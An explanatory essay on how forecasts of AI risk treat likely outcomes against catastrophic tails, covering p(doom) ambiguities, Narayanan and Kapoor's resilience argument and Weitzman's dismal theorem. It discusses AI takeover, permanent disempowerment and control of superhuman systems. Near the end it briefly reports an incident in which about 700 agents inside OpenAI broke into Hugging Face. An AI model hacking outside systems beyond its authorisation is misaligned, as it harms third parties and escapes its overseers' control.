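# Likely outcomes and catastrophic tails in forecasts of AI risk

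## Likely outcomes, tails and what a risk forecast measures

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do and how likely that harm is. Academics, AI companies, government bodies and professional forecasters make these estimates, which range from a single percentage to a detailed story of the next few years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) covers harms ranging from those that have already happened to human extinction. A public database it cites lists more than 1,000 incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, including crashes of self-driving cars and biased screening of job applicants. The paper traces the harms to people who misuse AI, to *misalignment* (a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted from it) and to the combined effect of many systems on society, as when institutions come to depend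 on them.

AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so forecasts of the worst outcomes rest heavily on judgement, and forecasters disagree. Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, but some arises because one person is describing the future she thinks most likely while another is describing an unlikely future in which very many people die. A few concepts from statistics can distinguish these two sources of disagreement.

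### Mode, median, mean and tail

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to four outcomes for the rest of this century. The probabilities are invented, and the outcomes leave out smaller death tolls.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| AI resembles earlier technologies, such as electricity or the internet | 60% | none |
| AI brings a far larger upheaval, which people survive in control of their future | 33% | none |
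| A catastrophe | 5% | a tenth |
| Extinction | 2% | all |

The *mode* is the most probable outcome, here the first row. To find the *median*, she lines up the outcomes from mildest to worst and adds their probabilities until she reaches half. That happens in the first row, so the median is also a world in which AI resembles earlier technologies. That outcome is survivable, yet 7% of the distribution, about one chance in fourteen, is disaster. Neither the mode nor the median reflects that risk. She could raise extinction from 2% to 30%, taking the points from the second row, without changing either.

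The *mean* does respond. To calculate it, she multiplies each row's death toll by its probability and adds the results. A 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity plus a 2% chance of losing everyone gives a mean of 2.5% of humanity, or about 200 million people at today's population. When the quantity is harm, this average is called *expected loss*. No row of the table describes a world in which 200 million people die, and four-fifths of the figure comes from the least likely row.

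A forecaster's *central scenario* is the outcome, or range of outcomes, they think most likely. The *tail* is the set of severe, improbable outcomes at the edge of the distribution, here the bottom two rows.

Economic forecasters faced the same choice of summary long ago. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecast as a "fan chart" of shaded bands that widen into the future. According to the Bank's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, the central projection is the mode, the single most likely path, and a separate judgement about whether the risks lean to one side determines the mean. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode understated average inflation over a run of years, the quantity that defined the Bank's own goal. He also found that the Bank's choice implied an "all-or-nothing" loss function, under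 which every miss costs the same regardless of size and the best forecast is the mode. This rule is questionable for inflation and a very strong assumption for a forecast whose misses include extinction. Anyone who reports only a central scenario should be ready to explain why the size of the miss does not matter for their purpose.

Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. If she split her first row into six kinds of ordinary technological change at 10% each, the great upheaval would become the most probable row, at 33%, even though her beliefs had not changed. The median would not move. Detailed scenarios have a similar problem, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable. Eli Lifland describes this trade-off between detail and probability in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on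 AI risk. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which very rapid AI progress begins in 2027, and he says that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

That scenario also shows how easily people confuse the mode with the median. When the team began writing, the scenario's timeline roughly matched the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication, Lifland says, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still considered the scenario's date one of the most likely years or close to it. Such a gap is normal in forecasts of arrival dates, because the probability can peak soon and then decline over decades. Each later year is less likely than the peak, but together the later years can hold more than half the probability. The team later had to correct press reports of its forecasts, and the AI Futures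 Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the most likely year for a milestone to arrive and the median date as the date by which the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%.

Whether an outcome is a tail risk depends on whose probability distribution is used. Extinction is in the tail for the forecaster in the table, but it is the central scenario for someone who gives it a 60% probability, and that person will hear "tail risk" as a refusal to consider the most likely outcome. Writers who call AI catastrophe a tail risk without saying whose distribution they mean are taking a side on how likely it is.

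A panel's median forecast is also easy to misread. Suppose five panellists put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median, 2%, is the middle estimate of how likely extinction is. It does not mean that the panel's middle outcome is survival with minor harm. Four of the five panellists expect survival and the fifth expects extinction, but the median would still be 2% if the fifth had said 3% or 99%. The mean of the five estimates is nearly 15%.

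### What counts as the catastrophe

The bottom two rows of the table describe very different events, and some of the worst outcomes that people fear from AI are not in the table.

Mass death is the most familiar kind of catastrophe. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and people can eventually recover. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and forecasters about such risks, counts an event as a *global catastrophe* if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

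An *existential catastrophe* is one from which there is no recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints that can overlap, including extinction and irreversible collapse. *Extinction* means that no humans remain alive. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction. People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an argument for extinction has to include a mechanism that reaches the survivors too. *Irreversible collapse* means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Centuries of ruin do not qualify if recovery is still possible, so anyone who predicts this endpoint has to explain why people could never rebuild.

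*Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity loses, for good, its influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This can happen without a disaster, while people are numerous, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch one route, in which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems because the systems make them better. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge or reverse a decision, until people keep their formal authority but lose effective influence. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. Disempowerment requires losing that power permanently, and deciding whether this has happened involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter.

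The relation between mass death and existential catastrophe fits in one line. Let $C$ be a mass-death catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, and let $E$ be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \text{ and } C) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

The first term covers existential outcomes that come with mass death. It equals $P(C) \times (1 - Q)$, where $Q$ is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. In the invented distribution, $P(C)$ is 7% and $Q$ is five-sevenths, which gives 2%, the figure in the extinction row. The other term covers existential outcomes without mass death, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. The identity holds for any probabilities and doesn't assume independence. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no estimates to it. It is useful as a check, because anyone who reports only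 the first term as the existential risk has set the other to zero and should say so.

The invented distribution sets it to zero because the second row stipulates that people stay in control. Suppose the forecaster decides instead that in 10 of those 33 percentage points, people live comfortably but AI systems permanently make every important decision. Her probability of mass death stays at 7% and her expected death toll at 2.5% of humanity, but her probability of existential catastrophe rises from 2% to 12%.

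The word "survivable" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that people stay alive, or that they stay alive and in control of their future, and which endpoints count as survivable depends on the meaning used.

| Outcome | People stay alive | People stay alive and in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death followed by recovery | yes, though very many die | yes |
| Irreversible collapse | some do | no, their prospects are gone for good |
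| Permanent disempowerment | yes | no |
| Extinction | no | no |

Two people can therefore agree that the likely path is survivable and hold opposite views of it. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, if the speaker counts only the most extreme outcomes as doom. Its example is a future in which AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the other reachable galaxies for themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, so it covers this future. One commenter thought it absurd to lump the loss of resources that nobody yet has with the violent death of everyone alive. The objection is a fair point about ordinary English, and a good reason to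 name the specific outcome each time instead of relying on the word "existential".

### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens, such as the chance of catastrophe given rapid AI progress by 2030. Conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements that an overall figure hides. For example, two forecasters might both put the risk at 5%. One is certain that AI will surpass human abilities this century and thinks disaster is 5% likely when it does. The other thinks such AI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that disaster is 50% likely if it does. A conditional forecast can also estimate a single term of the identity above. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, for instance, asks for the probability of "disempowerment without mass loss of life given AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds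 of mental work).

### What a bare p(doom) leaves out

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It began as shorthand on internet forums and became widely known in 2023. People usually quote it as a percentage without specifying the event, date or conditions.

In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that people who talk about p(doom) really mean the chance that humans die out soon, say within a hundred years. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant lists AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of all future value as competing readings, and thinks their probabilities are quite different. A commenter on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, illustrates the resulting confusion with an imaginary conversation. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment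 is very likely, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice reports 90% because she means disempowerment, and Bob reports 5% because he means extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to keep control of the future.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, including 50% for Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, by any route, in the same period. Only the second figure is close to 50%, and it covers outcomes other than extinction.

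Differing time frames cause as much confusion. King notes that one speaker may mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years and another the chance over 80 to 200 years. A reader pointed out under another copy of King's essay that someone can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 if they believe that today's language models will never reach general intelligence, but that AI that does reach it will be hard to align. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that surviving a stated period is a different event from surviving indefinitely.

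Estimates of the probability of disaster also differ in what they assume. Some people assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gets built, while others include the chance that nobody builds it. A second reader of King's essay objected that a single number also makes the risk look fixed, when it depends on what people do about the danger. The probability might be far lower under effective worldwide regulation than if governments do nothing. Participants in the LessWrong discussion considered asking for p(doom) if superintelligence comes soon and by present techniques. But one of them replied that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer might greatly overstate the actual risk, and that people would go on quoting it as a forecast of the actual path.

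Numbers can still be useful. The participant who complained about the competing readings also called "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question, and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving a figure. The event is explicit in that question. King similarly advises people who are comfortable with probability to drop the term and describe exactly which class of future events the figure covers.

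## The case for forecasting the likely path and leaving the tail without a number

Specifying the event and the date would clear up much of the confusion around p(doom), but some critics think the number would still be unfit for use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed this criticism furthest. They describe the future they expect from AI but refuse to put a probability on extinction, and they think governments should not act on anyone else's estimate.

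### The future they expect

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their central scenario in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy as those did, over decades, while people and institutions adapt and stay in charge. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

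Their argument for a slow pace separates steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change around them, a process called *diffusion*. Inventions can come quickly without speeding up the later steps. Safety is one reason the later steps are slow. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand real driving only as fast as safety allowed, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing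 against itself.

Organisations are also slow to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The other half of the scenario is human control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they deny that power, the ability to change one's environment, has to grow with them. People can audit a system before they deploy it, monitor it in use, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and regulation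 can fill the gaps. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They leave out military AI because they think it needs a separate analysis.

The economic half of this picture has persuaded some readers who reject the rest. One is the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* in May 2026. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations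 to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is their main reason for expecting a gradual transition, and it gives no protection against someone who wants to do harm.

### Why they reject extinction probabilities

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The number spread quickly, but some coverage shortened the time frame. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which dismisses the figure as a hunch, gives it as "by 2030".

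The following month Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they object that people treat an extinction estimate like any other quantitative forecast, although no validated model or method produced it. They say they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

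Forecasters usually estimate a probability by *induction*, or reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the record of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and it gets harder the more unusual the event is. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

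Forecasters can sometimes deduce a probability from a theory when they have no past cases. No one has observed an asteroid strike that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough for agriculture to collapse. This works because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on research and government, and nobody has an equivalent model of those. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the asteroid physics, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

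Any number for the tail would have to rest on subjective judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons contained speculation and hardly any quantitative models.

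A forecaster without a model can still point to her record as a reason to trust her. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other, and that standard scoring barely penalises people who overestimate small risks. To support the second point, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly, and G does the same except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make about a trillion.

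If G's floor is $\epsilon$, only a fraction $\epsilon$ of events falls below it, so the expected gap between the two average scores is about $\epsilon^2$ under the logarithmic score and $\epsilon^3$ under the Brier score. The noise in an average over $N$ events is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, which is smaller than the gap only when $N$ is of the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ for the logarithmic score or $1/\epsilon^6$ for the Brier score. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is a hundred million events for the first and a trillion for the second.

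The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck can hide the gap. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and the number needed would fall to roughly a hundred thousand under either rule. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So it is possible to detect a forecaster who inflates small risks, provided the events sometimes happen. That helps little with extinction, where the objection about unlike events still applies.

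Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score encourages caution, because giving 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a range in mind does best to report its upper end. This last argument is weaker because, as they note, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. They suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a true belief, but the mean is the right figure for decisions. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the chance of disaster is 0.01% and gives a 10% probability to its being 10%, her overall probability of disaster is about 1%. Her median is 0.01%, which would badly understate her own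 beliefs.

### What a state owes to people who disagree

The argument so far would apply to any use of these numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor object only to their use in public policy. They do not oppose extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But a government has to justify its use of power. They hold, as a core principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the release of *open models*, AI models that anyone can download and run, it would be asking companies and users to give up real benefits, and "a forecaster thinks the risk is 10%" would not be an adequate explanation.

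They are especially wary of extinction estimates because an error that would hardly matter in other estimates could decide policy. In a calculation of expected loss, even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. If the loss also includes everyone who might ever have been born, almost any probability is enough, and the reasoning starts to resemble Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is.

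Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that the burden of proof is unequal. In their view, anyone who uses a high estimate to argue for restrictions must answer the charge that it is inflated. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody is using low estimates to justify limits on freedom. Critics can reply that letting development continue also relies on a contested belief, that the risk is tolerable, and exposes people who reasonably reject that belief to the risk. Liberal states do require more justification for their own coercion than for private conduct, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But these states also restrict private conduct that endangers others, often before anyone has been hurt, so the principle cannot settle how much evidence of danger is enough.

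### What predictions are for

In a Financial Times column of September 2026, the economist Tim Harford writes that people make predictions to make conversation, get attention, build a reputation and, sometimes, help others decide. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. He sees more promise in a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast a range of AI disasters, the smallest of which involve the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn from them about the larger ones.

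Harford also doubts that a correct number would be enough. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not asked whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, and the company's strategy depended on the answer. An extinction percentage has the same defect, because different routes to disaster call for different defences. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of environmental predictions of doom, similarly argues for examining particular pathways to catastrophe.

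Harford's remedy for the mainframe company was to throw away the graphs and hire a science-fiction writer. That supports describing possible futures in detail, including bad ones, and it supports *AI 2027* at least as much as it supports a single central scenario.

### Resilience instead of a number

Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments choose policies that help across many possible futures. They call the approach *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, and include in it both making harm less likely when a shock comes and limiting the damage. They sort the policies into four groups:

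- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and capacity, for example through research funding, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government;
- preparing defences, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely through competition and open models, under several regulators instead of one.

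Narayanan and Kapoor take the history of computer security as their model. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and issued fixes faster. Programs that find flaws far better than an unaided person have been free to download for years and became standard tools for defenders. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic biology, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

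They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. By their 2026 estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, and one breakthrough that made training cheap could undo them. They admit that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that resilience, their alternative, requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the United States government is bad at, and that this is partly why restricting a few companies looks attractive.

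### The number behind a refusal

Anyone who accepts or rejects a costly safety policy seems to be using a probability, even if they won't state one. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, $r$ the fraction of that risk the policy removes, $L$ the loss and $c$ the policy's cost. Under the expected-loss rule, the policy is worth adopting when

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}.$$

In an invented example, a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and a policy would halve its risk while causing harm as bad as 4 million deaths. If a policy is worth adopting whenever the expected deaths it prevents outweigh the harm it causes, this one is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures and this rule but rejects the policy is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

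Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion because they dispute $r$. They wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and in 2025 they argued that nonproliferation does this by concentrating control, so that a single leak or failure affects everyone. If $r$ is negative, the policy is a mistake at any $p$. But the claim that $r$ is negative is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. A reader of the 2024 essay made this objection in a comment, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the danger is high.

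The direction of an effect is easier to judge than its size, so the two claims are not equally ambitious. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence while making matters worse if AI is normal. The sign of $r$ then depends on which world we are in, so choosing between the policies means giving some weight to each world. They propose dropping the expected-loss rule and looking for policies that people with very different beliefs could accept. That works for their first three groups. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two sides nearly agree on sharing policy among all stakeholders, with some weight for existential risk.

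### Outcomes with no recovery

The fourth group is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do no harm even if their assumptions are wrong. These policies fail that test, because they say that promoting competition and open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

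Learning from shocks can't help with extinction or permanent disempowerment, because nobody could apply the lesson afterwards. Resilience can still make those outcomes less likely, since hardened power grids and DNA screening would hinder a hostile AI system as well as a terrorist. The AI Futures Project accepts that this kind of control is valuable while AI is near human level but expects it to fail against systems far more capable than their overseers. The dispute is therefore largely about how capable AI will become. Resilience covers most of the tail if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not greatly outperform people who are themselves using AI, and otherwise covers only the part that arises while AI is near human level.

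Narayanan and Kapoor also give catastrophic misalignment less priority because they consider it a *speculative* risk, one whose true probability may be zero and which further research could resolve. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They say nuclear war is different because its probability reflects a future that nobody can know yet. The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It argues that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, with a quarter of those on the prediction site Metaculus putting its probability before 2050 below 16% and a quarter above 40%, and that undiscovered facts could settle either question. It adds that some people in early 2020 dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions, and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of acting as if uncertainty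 meant safety. The accusation goes too far, since they want defences now, but it does apply to any measure that would be worth taking only if the speculative risk turned out to be real.

### A median has two sides

"Normal technology" is a forecast of the median, so it leaves open how bad the more disruptive half of the distribution could be. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that the important question is what AI *might* do. The AI Futures Project says it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date or a probability for transformative AI, but they do make judgements about the tail in words. In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track",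 which seems hard to know without some idea of the odds.

They expect risks to arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, by which time it should have proved itself on smaller tasks. An incident in the summer of 2026 tested that assumption, when about 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it reached an outside company without any customer having deployed the agents. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria for calling a government intervention extraordinary is that it burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm. That criterion fits a developer whose product a criminal misuses, but not one whose own agents did the hacking, as OpenAI's did.

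Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of ignoring the tail by saying that the world should watch for signs that they are wrong, and they want forecasts for that purpose. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, which he calls extremely valuable. He and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks, its effects on jobs, and military spending on AI, because these can be checked within a few years, which lets forecasters build a track record. They warn that the questions have to be meaningful. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exam results. If they believed the figure for parity in the ordinary sense, they wrote, they would support making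 the safe transition to human-level AI a global priority.

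## The case for forecasting the tail separately

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a probability of extinction, partly because they think nobody can estimate it well. Insurers, emergency planners and some climate economists face the same difficulty with other dangers but still want a separate forecast of the tail, even a rough one. They want it because the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected harm, and a forecast of the likely path leaves those outcomes out.

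### Where the expected loss comes from

The invented forecaster in the first section gave extinction a 2% chance, which accounted for four-fifths of her expected death toll. With 8.3 billion people alive, that toll is 207.5 million. The two milder outcomes in her table add no deaths, so she could rewrite her central scenario without changing the total, but changing the chance of extinction changes it a great deal. The table below keeps her 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity fixed and offsets any change in the chance of extinction with an opposite change in the chance of an upheaval that people survive.

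| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share due to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8 million | 17% |
| 2% | 207.5 million | 80% |
| 10% | 871.5 million | 95% |

The 2022 tournament on existential risk showed that forecasters differ by a factor of a hundred, so the expected loss depends most on the input with the least evidence behind it. If the probability of extinction is 0.1%, the smaller catastrophe matters more than extinction, and a government might reasonably fund different defences. Publishing only the expected loss of 207.5 million hides this. Readers need the probability of each disaster, its size and the range of values that informed people would defend.

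Forecasts should not leave out an outcome just because it is unlikely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is between 0 and 5%. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or death in a given year, fall in that range. He attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail. Damage rises faster than temperature, and a given loss hurts people more when they are already poor, so a small chance of extreme warming can reduce expected welfare as much as a large chance of moderate warming.

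### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from the tail has no upper bound. Economists call this result the *dismal theorem*.

The case for forecasting the tail separately depends on *fat tails*. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls off so slowly that they can dominate the average. In their review for environmental economists, Conte and Kelly (2021) reserve the term for tails that shrink no faster than a polynomial. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks much faster, and a normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean only 0.13% of the time.

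Let $C$ be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Economists usually assume that an extra pound is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and a common formula sets its value at $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta = 2$, halving consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable. How much society should give up now for a little more consumption later depends on the average of $C^{-\eta}$ over all possible futures.

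If the logarithm of $C$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$, the average is finite:

$$E[C^{-\eta}] = e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

But nobody knows the variance of a process that has never happened before. A forecaster with limited data has to average over the values the variance might take, and under standard assumptions this turns the normal distribution into Student's *t* distribution, which has a fat tail. As $\log C$ falls, its probability now shrinks only polynomially while the value of an extra pound grows exponentially, so the average value of an extra pound is infinite.

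A simpler example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a catastrophe halves consumption once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, three times with probability 1/8, and so on. With $\eta = 2$, an extra pound in those worlds is worth 4, 16 and 64 times what it is worth today, so the average is

$$\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 16 + \tfrac18 \times 64 + \dots = 2 + 4 + 8 + \dots$$

which grows for ever. A forecaster who ignores everything beyond five halvings gets 62. If she stops at ten, when people have about a thousandth of today's consumption, she gets 2,046. Her answer depends almost entirely on the worst outcome she is willing to include.

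Weitzman avoided a literal infinity by putting a floor under consumption, which he linked to the value society places on survival. He proved that the average grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. Arguments about climate policy had long focused on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to harms in the distant future. Weitzman concluded that uncertainty about the tail can easily outweigh the effect of discounting.

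William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but he found that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. The halving example shows how much depends on those conditions. With $\eta = 1/2$ the series adds up to about 2.4. With $\eta = 2$ but much rarer disasters, whose probabilities run 1/2, 1/16, 1/512 and so on, it adds up to about 3.1. Weitzman's tail is fatter than the one in the example, and with it any positive $\eta$ gives an infinite average. Even then, a ceiling on the value of an extra pound makes the average finite. With that ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

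By 2011 Nordhaus and Weitzman were closer in their views than the theorem's name suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, wrote that tail events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when benefit–cost analysis applies. Weitzman (2011), in the same symposium, wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to their particular form.

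Even under the theorem, the expected death toll from AI is finite, because no disaster can kill more than the 8.3 billion people alive. The expected loss becomes infinite only if the forecaster includes something without a limit, such as an endless future population or a value of consumption that rises forever as people get poorer. Weitzman's point about ignorance does apply to AI. The forecaster in the previous section who was 90% sure that the risk was 0.01% still arrived at an overall estimate of about 1%, nearly all of it from her doubts about her own model.

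### Single forecasts and the size of the disaster

The same problem came up in a 2022 dispute over pandemic forecasting. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued against predicting a single number for a fat-tailed quantity, using COVID-19 as their example. Pandemic deaths vary so much that the average of past pandemics is a poor guide to the true average, and the next pandemic can kill more people than all earlier ones combined. In their view, anyone managing such a risk has to study the extremes and act early against a threat that multiplies, without waiting for a good forecast.

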